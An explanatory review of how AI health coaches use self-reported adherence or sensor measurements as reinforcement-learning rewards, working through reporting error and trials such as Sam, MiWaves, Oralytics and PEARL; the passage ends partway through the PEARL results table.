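# Self-reported adherence as a reward signal for AI coaches

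## How an AI coach learns from what its clients say

An AI coach is software that talks with or messages a person over weeks or months to help them carry out a behaviour such as exercising, taking medicine or quitting smoking. Some coaches follow fixed rules, while others learn by trying different suggestions, scoring how each one went, and repeating what scored well. Designers would like to score adherence, which is how far a person does what they agreed to do or what a clinician prescribed, such as taking doses or going for walks. They can cheaply collect self-reports, which are people's own statements of what they did, given in a questionnaire, diary or chat. Measured behaviour, which comes from a sensor, laboratory test or other record independent of the person's word, costs more to collect, and for some behaviours nobody yet has a practical way to collect it.

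Coaches that learn mostly use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) explains why this suits coaching. The software learns which options work by trying them, it can account for how today's message affects how receptive the person will be tomorrow, and it can adjust as those effects change, as long as it keeps experimenting. Researchers have applied the approach to tooth care, physical activity and quitting smoking.

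### One check-in, step by step

On Monday evening, an AI coach proposes that a client take a 20-minute walk before dinner on Tuesday. The coach could have worded the message differently, suggested a shorter walk or sent nothing, so the proposal counts as a choice. The coach records that choice along with details of the situation, such as the day of the week and how the client's last week went. On Wednesday morning, it asks whether the client took the walk.

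The client first has to work out what the question covers, such as whether a 12-minute trip to the shop counts. Then they have to remember what they did on Tuesday, which is harder on Sunday than on Wednesday. Then they decide what to say, and type "mostly, yes". The software records answers as 1 for done or 0 for not done. It has no code for "mostly", so somebody decided in advance to record it as 1.

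Finally, the coach updates the average for the wording it used, based only on the client's answer and not on whether the client took the walk. Say the coach has sent this wording 20 times and received 12 yeses, an average of 0.60. The client's new yes raises the average to 13 out of 21, or 0.62, and the coach becomes slightly more likely to use the wording again. A no would have lowered the average to 0.57.

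In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a WhatsApp walking coach that texted users a nudge every 48 hours. It then asked how they had been, whether they had managed the activity discussed last time, and how they had felt while doing it. The team worded the questions to encourage users to admit when they had fallen short, so that the chatbot would have something to respond to with empathy. The coach stored a summary of the answers for the next conversation but did not use them to update a reward score.

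### Reward, policy and reward model

The reward is the number a learning system is trained to maximize. In the example, it is the coded answer, 1 or 0. The policy is the coach's current rule for choosing what to say or do in each situation. *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a policy that sends a motivational message to someone who has not yet met their daily step goal.

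Most trials of this kind use Thompson sampling to choose between options whose rewards are still uncertain. For each option, the system keeps a probability distribution over the expected reward, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option that has been tried only a few times has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws high and is tried again, while an option with a long record of poor results almost never is.

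Designers choose the reward before the learning starts. Mandyam and colleagues point out that earlier systems mostly rewarded one shared outcome, such as step count, on the assumption that everyone wants more of it. Their own algorithm bases the reward on each person's goals. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) uses a reward that adds a fixed value each time the patient follows a recommendation and subtracts a penalty when the patient's state drops low enough to threaten dropout. This formula rewards adherence itself, but a working app needs an observable proxy for adherence, and for a walk or a low-salt lunch the obvious proxy is the patient's own report.

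*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose a reward for the algorithm in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The team considered ecological momentary assessment (EMA), which means sending people short questions several times a day about what they are doing or have just done. They rejected it because they thought it would burden participants, many answers would go missing, and the answers might not reflect what people ate. Laboratory tests of salt intake were too slow, and no sensor could detect a low-salt choice, so they rewarded the algorithm when the participant opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a restaurant or grocery store. They acknowledge that a person who has learned to pick low-salt food may stop needing the app, and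 the algorithm would then miss out on the reward even though the person had succeeded.

LowSalt4Life 2 uses online learning, in which the policy updates while people are using the coach. The updates can come after every answer or, as in this trial, only two and four months after a participant joins. Online learning creates a feedback loop, because the coach's messages influence the answers that shape its next messages.

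The alternative is to learn from logged conversations. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) took 280 turns that seven students had rated from one to five stars and estimated how other policies would have scored. Their method gives extra weight to turns in which the coach happened to do what the candidate policy would have done. They compared only rules for when to use a tool, such as web search, and how long to make the reply, without changing the language model. Always using a tool scored best on average but badly for users with low health literacy and high confidence. Seven students are too few to settle this. The reward combined star ratings, whether the tool worked, and a small engagement term, so a student who never exercised could still have produced a high score.

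A reward model is a learned function that predicts the reward for a coaching action or a whole conversation, so that training can continue without a client answering each time. Chatbot makers rely heavily on reward models. The RLHF Book describes the standard recipe, in which developers train a language model to follow requests, fit a reward model to human preferences they have collected, and then train the language model to score well on that reward model. If a coach's developers fit the reward model to self-reports, it will learn to predict what clients say, including their mistakes.

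### What a "yes" is worth

Three quantities describe the reporting problem. Let *p* be the chance that the behaviour happens. Let *s* be the sensitivity of reports, the share of completed actions that clients report as completed. Let *f* be their false-positive rate, the share of actions not done that clients nonetheless report as done. With invented values of *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, a hundred check-ins come out like this:

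| | Client says yes | Client says no |
|---|---|---|
| Walked | 45 (*ps*) | 5 (*p*(1 − *s*)) |
| Did not walk | 10 ((1 − *p*)*f*) | 40 ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)) |

The coach sees only the columns. Its expected reward per check-in is the share of yeses:

expected report = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

In this example, the reported rate is 0.55 and the true rate is 0.50. The five-point overstatement does no harm by itself, because the coach only needs to rank its messages. If *s* and *f* are the same for two messages, the difference between their reported rates is (*s* − *f*) times the difference between their true rates. As long as *s* exceeds *f*, the better message still has the higher reported rate, but the margin is smaller and the coach needs more check-ins to detect it.

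Problems arise when reporting error differs between treatments, which is called differential error. Suppose a second message appeals to the client's wish to please. Fewer people walk (*p* = 0.45), but more of those who stay home say they walked (*f* = 0.4). The expected report is 0.405 + 0.22, or 0.625. The coach will come to prefer the second message, even though it produces less walking.

Some errors come from forgetting, and some from misreading the question, as with the 12-minute trip to the shop. Social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, mostly pushes *f* up. Missing answers are a different problem because there is no obvious way to code them. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), they can reflect disengagement. If the software skips days without an answer, clients who have given up drop out of the average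 and the coach looks better than it is. Scoring those days as 0 instead would penalize a good message when the client didn't answer because of a dead phone battery.

Asking can also change what clients do or how they answer. Behavioural reactivity is a change in what people do because someone asks about it or measures it, and it changes *p*. Reporting reactivity is a change in how people answer over repeated questioning, without a matching change in what they do, and it changes *s* or *f*. For example, a client who learns that "no" brings three follow-up questions and "yes" ends the chat has a reason to say "yes".

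### AI coaching in late 2026

The most visible AI coaches now come with a watch or a wristband. Google took its Health Coach out of preview on May 19, 2026 and began selling it worldwide as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription. The coach uses fitness and sleep data, nutrition logs, local weather and, if the user agrees, medical records. Holt (2026) reported in *Samsung aims to help you make more sense of health data* that Samsung opened a beta of its Health Assistant chatbot to US users in July. In September, Apple (2026) announced a redesigned Health app, due later in the year, with personalised recommendations based on the user's data. On November 30, Stinson (2026) reported in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* that even diehard users had complained about Google's coach.

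An AI coach that uses data from a wearable still relies partly on what the client tells it. A reviewer for The Independent found in February that Fitbit's coach would reschedule a run for anyone who said it was raining, without checking the weather (*Fitbit's new AI coach finally makes sense of your health data*). Users can also enter a workout that the device never recorded, according to Android Planet's *Google Health Coach*.

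AI coaches usually adapt to their users by a simpler method than learning from results. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) explains that Google's coach runs on Gemini models under written instructions, with one agent handling the conversation, another analysing the data and a third supplying fitness expertise. It adapts because the model's input includes the user's data and earlier chats. Google improves the product through evaluations that include more than a million human annotations, along with the coach's real-world performance. Patel and Thng don't specify what counts as good performance, and they describe no step in which a finished or skipped workout updates a policy.

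*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems in a four-week field study. The 54 participants, most of them from universities, received daily exercise messages from all five in random order. Two systems chose the persuasion technique with a contextual bandit, which picks one option for the current situation and learns only from the immediate reward. The other three were random templates, a language model with no memory, and a language model that could read the recent history. Participants found the language models' messages more helpful than the templates, and adding the bandit to a language model brought no further gain. But the bandits' only reward was the participant's rating of how helpful the message was, so the result is only weak evidence about a coach that learns from exercise.

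Sweetch, a diabetes-prevention app, comes closer to learning from outcomes. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026) describes how its notifications use a reinforcement learning algorithm that assigns rewards or penalties according to user behaviour. The inputs include measurements from a Bluetooth scale and the phone's motion sensor, as well as meal logs that users report themselves. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports a year-long trial with 368 adults, in which 31.7% of those referred to the app met the benchmark for reducing diabetes risk, compared with 31.9% of those referred to human coaches. Staff weighed the participants and tested their blood, and wrist monitors recorded activity, so the result doesn't depend on self-report. However, the trial tested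 the whole app, so it can't show how much the learning contributed.

Other companies disclose less. In *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025), Slingshot AI announced that its chatbot uses reinforcement learning on "signals from the conversation", but did not name them.

AI coaches have also entered primary care. In June 2026 the New Zealand company Groov announced that one session with its AI Health Coach raised users' confidence and ability to manage their health by 32%. FutureFive's *Groov AI health coach lifts user confidence by 32%* (2026) adds that users rated their confidence in following through on their plan at 8 out of 10. A month later Tāmaki Health, a large clinic group, brought the coach into routine care. *Tāmaki Health launches AI coach for primary care patients* (Tarre, 2026) describes the 32% as an average of what users reported, rising to 75% in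 the second month. These figures are clients' ratings of themselves. The ratings may well be sincere, but confidence in a plan is only a prediction of following it, and nobody has published how many of the plans people carried out. Tāmaki Health intends to assess health outcomes as the rollout continues.

Measures of use also don't show whether clients change their behaviour. When Grow Therapy (2026) launched a coach for use between therapy sessions, it reported that patients had already sent the coach more than 800,000 messages. Even careful research can leave behaviour unmeasured. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) at Google had certified lifestyle coaches judge which AI-written plans people would be more likely to stick to, but nobody tried the plans. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Bloom, an exercise app. Adding a language-model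 coach to Bloom increased time in the app fivefold and shifted people's attitudes to exercise in surveys, but average physical activity stayed about the same as without the coach.

Payments may soon depend on the difference. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It*, a US Medicare pilot that was due to start in July 2026 pays providers, including some with mental-health chatbots, set rates tied to health outcomes.

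There are four main views on what a learning coach should use as its reward. The first is to use clients' reports, as the designers of a smoking-cessation coach at Delft did. The second is to use sensors, as in the toothbrushing trial Oralytics and a trial with Fitbit trackers. The third is to use reports but correct them with audits, which check behaviour objectively for a small sample of reports. The fourth is to keep the coach away from the measurement, so that it can't influence the number used to score it. The choice depends on four disputed questions: how far reports differ from measured behaviour, whether being asked changes what people do or only what they say, whether a coach can raise reported adherence without changing behaviour, and whether occasional audits can keep up with a coach that is still learning.

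## The case for using self-reports as the reward

For some of the activities a coach assigns, only the client knows whether they did them. A watch or a blood test can't detect that someone let a craving pass, or decided in advance what to say when a friend offers a cigarette. Relaxation practice is also hard to verify, because a watch can register a slower heart rate, but sitting down to watch television lowers it too. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, would have liked a more objective measure than people's own ratings of effort, but they did not see how to get one for every activity. Their example was printing a picture and putting it up. A photograph might verify that activity, but not another of theirs, in which smokers envision quitting as a fighting match.

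Even when a trace exists, it may come too late. A smoking coach is meant to help people quit for good, and it can take months or years to find out whether someone has. In the meantime, other events, such as a cancer diagnosis, can also affect whether the person stays off cigarettes. A self-report on this week's activity arrives within days, so other events have less time to affect the result.

Self-reports are also cheap, and researchers rely on them heavily. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao, 2025) reviewed 314 studies published between 2019 and 2024 whose main outcome was medication adherence. Of these, 225 (72%) used self-report questionnaires, 69 used pharmacy refill records, 19 used electronic monitoring and four used biological tests. According to the review, questionnaires are popular because they are convenient and inexpensive, but they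 are less precise.

The popularity of self-reports doesn't make them accurate, but the alternatives also miss part of the behaviour. Refill records show that someone collected the pills, and an electronic cap logs each time the bottle opens, but neither shows whether the client took the medicine. A coach's designers can also choose a better question than many of these studies used. The most common questionnaire, the Morisky scale, mixes missed doses with feelings and circumstances, whereas a coach can ask how many days last week the client took the medicine.

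### Why a constant error can leave the ranking intact

Because a coach only has to rank its messages, it can learn from answers that are wrong quite often.

Collecting the terms in *p* turns the formula for the expected report, *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, into

expected report = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

This is a straight line that starts at *f* and has slope *s* − *f*. If *s* and *f* are the same for every action the coach can take, the starting point cancels out when the coach compares two actions, leaving only the slope.

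A positive slope keeps the actions in their true order. If *s* equals *f*, the answers carry no information. The coach would learn the wrong ranking only if *s* were below *f*, that is, if people who took the walk were less likely to report taking it than people who stayed at home.

Misreporting does weaken the signal. With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20 the slope is 0.75, so a message that raises true adherence by 10 points, from 50% to 60%, raises reported adherence by 7.5 points, from 57.5% to 65%. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap three-quarters as wide takes about 1/0.75², or roughly 1.8, times as many answers.

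That figure assumes reports and true outcomes are equally noisy, which is about right when half the clients comply. The table gives the approximate number of answers per message needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain at the 5% significance level, with the same *s* and *f*.

| True adherence, message A and B | Reported adherence | Answers needed, perfect measurement | Answers needed, self-report |
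|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 27.5% and 35% | 200 | 600 |
| 50% and 60% | 57.5% and 65% | 380 | 660 |
| 80% and 90% | 80% and 87.5% | 200 | 380 |

Self-reports are least efficient for the clients who are struggling most, as the top row shows. When only 10% of clients do the activity, a hundred check-ins produce 9.5 true yeses and 18 false ones, and the coach needs three times as much data as it would with a perfect measurement. Even then, self-reports are cheaper if a perfect measurement costs more than three times as much per check-in.

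Clients also differ in how candid they are. This matters less if the coach learns separately for each client, because it then compares a habitual exaggerator's reports only with that client's other reports. A coach that pools everyone's answers can favour the wrong message even if each client's error never changes, because candid clients have a steeper slope and so count for more. Suppose half the clients are perfectly candid (slope 1) and half answer almost at random (slope 0.2). A message that raises adherence by 10 points in the candid half and lowers it by 20 in the other half lowers true adherence by 5 points on average, but raises reported adherence by 3. This can happen only when a message affects the two groups in opposite directions, which is probably uncommon, but the possibility is a reason to let the coach personalise.

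### Do reports carry enough information?

The argument requires *s* to exceed *f*, which can be tested in HIV treatment. The drugs usually push the virus below detectable levels in people who take them regularly, so a blood test provides an independent check on what patients report. *Self-Reported Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy for HIV-1 Infection and Virologic Treatment Response* (Nieuwkerk and Oort, 2005) pooled studies that measured both self-reported adherence and viral load. Patients classed as non-adherent by their own reports had more than twice the odds of a detectable viral load. The reports clearly separated people who took their drugs from people who didn't, though far from perfectly. Drug resistance also raises viral load, so even completely accurate reports would not have predicted viral load perfectly.

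The evidence for self-reports is less favourable for other treatments. Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao cite a study of cholesterol-lowering treatment in which electronically monitored adherence was associated with lower cholesterol, but subjective measures were not. The gap between *s* and *f* evidently depends on the behaviour and the question, so a designer would want to estimate it before relying on reports.

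People may answer a software coach more frankly than a human one. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people talk to a virtual interviewer, telling some that a computer was running it and others that a person was. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosure and did less to manage the impression they made, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. If the same holds for missed doses and skipped walks, *f* should be lower for an AI coach than for a nurse. However, the experiment covered only a single interview. A client who has chatted with the same coach every day for three months may care more about making a good impression on it, and people who are more willing to disclose may still report inaccurately.

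### The Delft coach for smokers

Researchers at Delft University of Technology built Sam, a text-based coach whose reward comes entirely from self-report. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022) describe it in *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*. Sam talked with daily smokers who were considering or preparing to quit, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each smoker had up to five sessions of five to eight minutes in May and June 2021. The dataset covers 2,366 persuasive messages sent to 671 people.

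In each session Sam proposed a small activity from a pool of 24, such as writing down reasons for quitting and ranking them. Half of the activities were about becoming more physically active, which may make quitting easier. The learning problem had these parts:

- **State.** Sam asked ten questions about the person's capability, opportunity and motivation to do the activity. The team reduced each answer to above or below average and kept the three most informative, which gives 2³ = 8 possible states. One set of three was whether people thought the activity was a good thing to do, thought they could do it, and knew why it mattered.
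- **Action.** Sam could cite experts (authority), appeal to the person's decision to quit (commitment), appeal to what similar people would think (consensus), ask for an if-then plan, or use no persuasion.
- **Reward.** At the next session, Sam asked how much effort the person had put into the activity, from 0 to 10.

The team converted each effort answer *e* to a reward between −1 and 1, using the average answer *ē*:

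*r* = −1 + *e*/*ē* if *e* is below *ē*

*r* = 1 − (10 − *e*)/(10 − *ē*) if *e* is above *ē*

An average answer earns 0. With an average of 5.5, close to what people reported for their first activity, an 8 earns 0.56 and a 2 earns −0.64. Effort isn't a yes or no, so *s* and *f* don't apply directly, but an argument similar to the ranking one does. If everyone adds a point to their answer, the average also rises by a point, and most of the exaggeration cancels out of the reward. The cancellation is less exact near the top of the scale, where people have no room to exaggerate.

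Sam chose persuasion types at random in the first two sessions. The team then trained four algorithms on the answers of the first 516 people to finish the second session, and did not update them afterwards. The first and simplest algorithm used the persuasion type with the best average reward overall. The second used the best type for the person's current state. The third also took future states into account by adding the expected rewards from later sessions, with each session counting 0.85 times as much as the one before. The fourth did the same but gave more weight to data from people with a similar personality and readiness to exercise.

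Average effort differed little between the algorithms. In the final measurement, it was 5.88 with the algorithm that considered future states, 5.59 with the simplest one and 5.11 with the one that weighted similar people. Across both algorithm-driven sessions, the estimated probability that more complex algorithms raised effort more was only 0.39. The more complex ones did seem to improve relative to the simpler ones from the first of those sessions to the second (0.70), especially among people who found the activities interesting and relevant (0.96). But in the first session, the four averages were within 0.29 points of each other, or about 0.10 standard deviations. The difference associated with involvement was much larger. Under the best-performing algorithm, people who felt involved in the activities reported 2.84 points more effort than people who didn't.

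Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations with the same 80% chance takes about 1,600 answers per option, and the smallest group in the last session had 129 people, so the trial provides little evidence about which algorithm is best. It does strengthen the case for self-report, though. If the differences between messages are this small, a coach needs thousands of observations to find them, and only a reward that is easy to collect will provide that many.

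The trial can't show whether the algorithms changed effort or only reports of it, because the same answers served as both the reward and the main outcome. As a precaution, Albers and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on how they reported. They also suggest adding a more objective measure, but doubt that one is feasible for an activity such as putting up a no-smoking rule where one sees it every day. They defend effort as a stand-in for quitting by citing earlier research that links preparatory activities to abstinence. They conclude that persuasion algorithms of this kind have a small impact on behaviour.

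In *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2023) also used their data to simulate a longer period of coaching, comparing the best, average and worst ways of choosing a persuasion type. After 100 simulated steps, the average reward was 0.17 under the best policy, 0.02 under the average one and −0.13 under the worst. So the choice of message may matter more as coaching goes on. The simulation assumes that people respond to a message the same way the hundredth time as the first, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful, and its only measure of behaviour is reported effort.

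A successor coach, Mel, learned which activity to propose instead of how to persuade. In the 2025 study, 542 smokers supplied 1,710 usable records. Four smoking-cessation experts estimated how much each activity should build each of six competencies, such as practical skills or motivation. The reward multiplied these estimates by the effort a person reported, and gave no credit for competencies the person had already fully built. For example, progressive muscle relaxation contributes 0.75, 1 and 0.44 to three competencies. If a person reports middling effort (0.5) and has already mastered the second competency, the remaining products are 0.375 and 0.22. The model rounds each to the nearest third and adds them, which gives a reward of 0.66.

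In simulations, five activities chosen by the full model built 91% of the competencies, compared with 54% for five random ones. The model calculated these percentages from reported effort and the experts' ratings, and nobody tested the smokers' skills. The paper says that someone who puts in maximum effort may still not have learned what the activity was meant to teach.

Both coaches came from the Dutch Perfect Fit programme, which has since tested a complete quit-smoking and exercise app with the public. *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Acceptability of Perfect Fit* (van Vliet, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) followed 100 adult smokers in the Netherlands for about 16 weeks. The app's coach, again called Sam, used data from a Garmin watch to set daily step goals, but much of its other coaching, such as weekly reflections on progress, relied on conversation. Users gave the app 2.79 out of 4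 for satisfaction but were less positive about the coach, whose average acceptance score was −0.27 on a scale from −3 to 3.

Frequent connection problems with the watch disrupted the programme, which is a practical reason to use self-reports. The 12 interviews gave mixed evidence on whether users would be candid with the coach. Some valued its anonymity, while others would have preferred a human because they would have felt more accountable. The second group may be right, since people may lapse more readily when a lapse is easy to admit. The study assessed feasibility and had no comparison group, so it doesn't test reported effort as a reward.

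### MiWaves and rewarding the check-in

A coach can also use self-reports without rewarding the answer that people are most tempted to falsify. MiWaves is an app that helps people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out how its software decides twice a day whether to send a supportive message. The pilot ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants, each of whom took part for 30 days and so faced 60 of these decisions. The reward had four levels:

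| Reward | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neither used the app nor completed the check-in |
| 1 | Browsed the app for more than 10 seconds but did not complete the check-in |
| 2 | Completed the check-in and said they had not thought about or used any idea from the messages |
| 3 | Completed the check-in and said they had |

The check-in asked about cannabis use, but the software used the answer only to help describe the person's current state, not to calculate the reward. Someone who reported smoking all day produced the same reward as someone who reported none, so messages that made people hide their use would not have raised it. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* shows the question, which covers only the past 12 hours, so people have little to remember.

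Two of the three points come from data the app records itself, and only the last depends on what the participant reports. The design also handles missing answers, a problem for a coach that rewards a "yes", by giving a missed check-in a low reward. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *reBandit* that, when setting the state, the software treated a missing answer as cannabis use because they expected participants to be using regularly.

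The MiWaves model also shows how the ranking argument works inside real software. It splits the predicted reward into two parts:

reward = baseline(state) + action × advantage(state) + noise

The action is 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline is the reward without a message, and the advantage is the extra reward from sending one. The decision depends only on the advantage. If participants overstate how often they used the ideas by the same amount with and without a message, the exaggeration raises the baseline but doesn't affect the decision. The model estimates the baseline and the advantage for each person, partly using data from other participants, so it can account for some people exaggerating more than others.

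The drawback of this protection is that the reward assumes people who engage more with the app will use less cannabis. A participant who completed every check-in would produce the same reward whether or not they cut down. *reBandit* also justifies rewarding engagement on more practical grounds, since researchers need it to assess the intervention after the study.

*It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants engaged with 77% of check-ins. Of the 112 who answered the closing survey, 102 felt comfortable answering the personal questions. One wrote that the check-ins had "forced me to confront how much weed I was smoking" and had led them to cut down. This makes it plausible that higher engagement reduces cannabis use for some users, but the paper analyses participants' experience of the app and doesn't test that effect.

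### The assumption behind the ranking argument

In the derivation, *s* and *f* had no label for the action, because they were the same whatever the coach did. Without that assumption, the expected report for an action *a* is

*f*<sub>*a*</sub> + (*s*<sub>*a*</sub> − *f*<sub>*a*</sub>)*p*<sub>*a*</sub>

and *f* no longer cancels when the coach compares two actions. That is how the message that played on the client's wish to please could win while producing less walking. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the average settles ever more firmly on the wrong number. Nor does assigning messages at random, since the error is part of what the message causes.

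This could easily have happened with the Delft coach. Sam complimented people who reported a lot of effort, whichever persuasion type it had used. The praise may well have encouraged exaggeration, but if it inflated all the answers equally, it did little harm to the ranking. The persuasion types themselves may have inflated answers by different amounts. A smoker who does nothing after Sam reminds them of their decision to quit has more to be embarrassed about at the next session than one who received no persuasion. Commitment had the highest average reward of any persuasion type in the training data, but without a second measure of effort, we can't tell from the data how much of that reward came from people trying harder.

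## The case for rewarding measured behaviour instead

For some behaviours, a coach can get the direct measurement that the Delft team lacked every day, without asking the client anything. Toothbrushes can time brushing, wristbands can count steps, and pill bottles can log when someone opens them.

Sensors also make mistakes. A wristband misses steps while it is charging and may count steps that nobody took, so it has its own *s* and *f*, and its expected reading follows the same formula as the expected report. The case for sensors is that their errors are less likely to depend on which message the coach sent. A message can make a client embarrassed to admit they stayed at home, but that embarrassment doesn't add steps to the wristband's count.

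Measured behaviour also takes more work to fake. A client can type a false "yes" in a second, but faking a brushing session means running the brush for two minutes, which is little easier than actually brushing. Sensors also record how much a client does. If a message gets someone to brush for 90 seconds instead of 60, the coach can learn from the difference, while the answer to "did you brush?" would be "yes" both times.

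### A reward from a toothbrush

Oralytics is an app that decides twice a day whether to send someone a prompt about brushing their teeth. Its reward comes from a Bluetooth toothbrush. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a brushing session, in seconds, as

*Q* = min(*B* − *P*, 180)

Here *B* is how long the person brushed and *P* is how long they pressed too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110, and someone who doesn't brush scores 0.

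The cap of 180 seconds keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to over-brush. Dentists recommend two minutes, but *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a maximum of 473 seconds in an earlier toothbrush study. Without a cap, that session would have counted for almost as much as four two-minute sessions, and any message sent just before it would have appeared very effective. The score still rises between two and three minutes, so the algorithm can gain a little by getting people to brush longer than they need to.

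The algorithm doesn't learn from *Q* alone. Like any contextual bandit, it ignores later effects, but a prompt sent today may annoy someone into ignoring tomorrow's. The team expected 140 decisions per person to be too few for learning such delayed effects from the data, so it subtracted a penalty instead:

reward = *Q* − *C*

If the app sends no prompt, *C* is zero. If it sends one, *C* is the sum of two charges:

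- The app incurs the first charge if the person has been brushing well (an average *Q* above 111) and has received prompts at more than half of recent decisions.
- It incurs the second if the person has received prompts at more than 80% of recent decisions, however well they brush.

"Recent" covers the last 14 decisions, or one week, and the latest ones count most. The team planned to set each penalty at 100 seconds. For a good brusher who has received prompts 60% of the time, another prompt would be worth sending only if it added more than 100 seconds of brushing. At 90%, both penalties apply, and the prompt would have to add more than 200 seconds, which the cap makes impossible. With these values, the penalties work almost like a rule against sending too many prompts.

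The evidence for the penalty came from simulated trials, in which an algorithm with no penalty always did worst. But the simulated users became less responsive under exactly the conditions that triggered the penalty. The trials therefore show that a penalty helps if the designers are right about what annoys people, but don't test that assumption. Part of the reward still depended on the team's judgement, even with a sensor.

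### What the Oralytics trial found

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system performed. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024 and followed each for 70 days. Every Sunday the algorithm updated a single model using everyone's data. An engineering fault spoiled seven participants' data, leaving 72 for the analysis.

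The team asked whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help or had only picked up noise. It chose 16 situations and, for each, reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no benefit in that situation. If the real algorithm's estimates looked like the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably chance. The paper highlights three situations:

| Situation | What the algorithm estimated | Likely explanation |
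|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing (about 28 seconds), few recent prompts, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | Real learning |
| Morning, good brushing (about 100 seconds), more recent prompts, app opened the day before | Prompts don't help | Real learning |
| Morning, poor brushing, more recent prompts, app not opened the day before | Prompts help | Chance |

The algorithm found usable patterns in a small and noisy dataset. The team also ran simulations comparing the single shared model with separate models for each person, and average brushing quality was almost identical (69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate ones). A toothbrush reading doesn't depend on the user's honesty, so Oralytics could pool its data without the distortion that pooling self-reports can cause.

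None of this shows that people brushed better because of the prompts. In the 2024 paper, the team left that question to a later analysis, which they do not appear to have published as of late 2026.

More recent work on the same data found that many prompts came too late, a problem that an accurate sensor doesn't solve. The app timed its prompts by the brushing times participants gave when they joined, and never updated those times. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, compared them with the toothbrush records, dividing each day into a morning and an evening window. In 47.6% of the 1,808 windows that contained both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived.

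Some prompts came too late because they relied on people's own reports of when they usually brushed, and many people were wrong or later changed their routine. A prompt that arrives after a session is over can't have improved it, so that session's score doesn't show whether the prompt works, however precisely the toothbrush timed the brushing. Late prompts dilute the measured benefit of prompting, and the coach needs more data to detect it.

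A follow-up trial now uses the toothbrush data to predict when each person will brush and times the prompts accordingly. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of the scheduled prompt times fell within the three hours before a brushing session, compared with 48.8% for the times participants had supplied. According to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, the trial will enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027. Everyone uses the toothbrush, but only the intervention group receives coaching, so the trial should show whether the coaching improves brushing. It will provide less evidence about learning from a brushing-quality reward, because the system Gullapalli and colleagues describe adapts only the timing of prompts and decides whether to send each one by the equivalent of a coin toss.

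### PEARL and the step count

The largest test of a sensor-based reward was PEARL, a Google trial in the Fitbit app that randomized 13,463 US users to four groups for 60 days in 2024 (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). One group received no nudges. The other three received one nudge a day from the same library of about 155 messages. For the second group, the app picked the theme and time of day at random. For the third, it favoured themes that addressed the barriers people had described in an entry survey. For the fourth, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose among 12 combinations of six themes and two delivery times.

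The algorithm's reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after the nudge:

*r* = (*y* − *y*₀)/*y*₀

Here *y* is the number of steps in those 24 hours and *y*₀ is the person's average before the study, matched for the time of the nudge and for weekdays or weekends. If someone who normally takes 5,000 steps takes 6,000 after a nudge, the reward is 0.2. The same extra 1,000 steps from someone who normally takes 2,500 would give a reward of 0.4, so the reward favours getting inactive people moving. Each week the team retrained the model on all the nudges and rewards so far.

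The analysis covered 7,711 people, whose average daily steps were as follows:

| Group | Month before the study | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nudges (control) | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random nudges | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Nudges based on the entry survey | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

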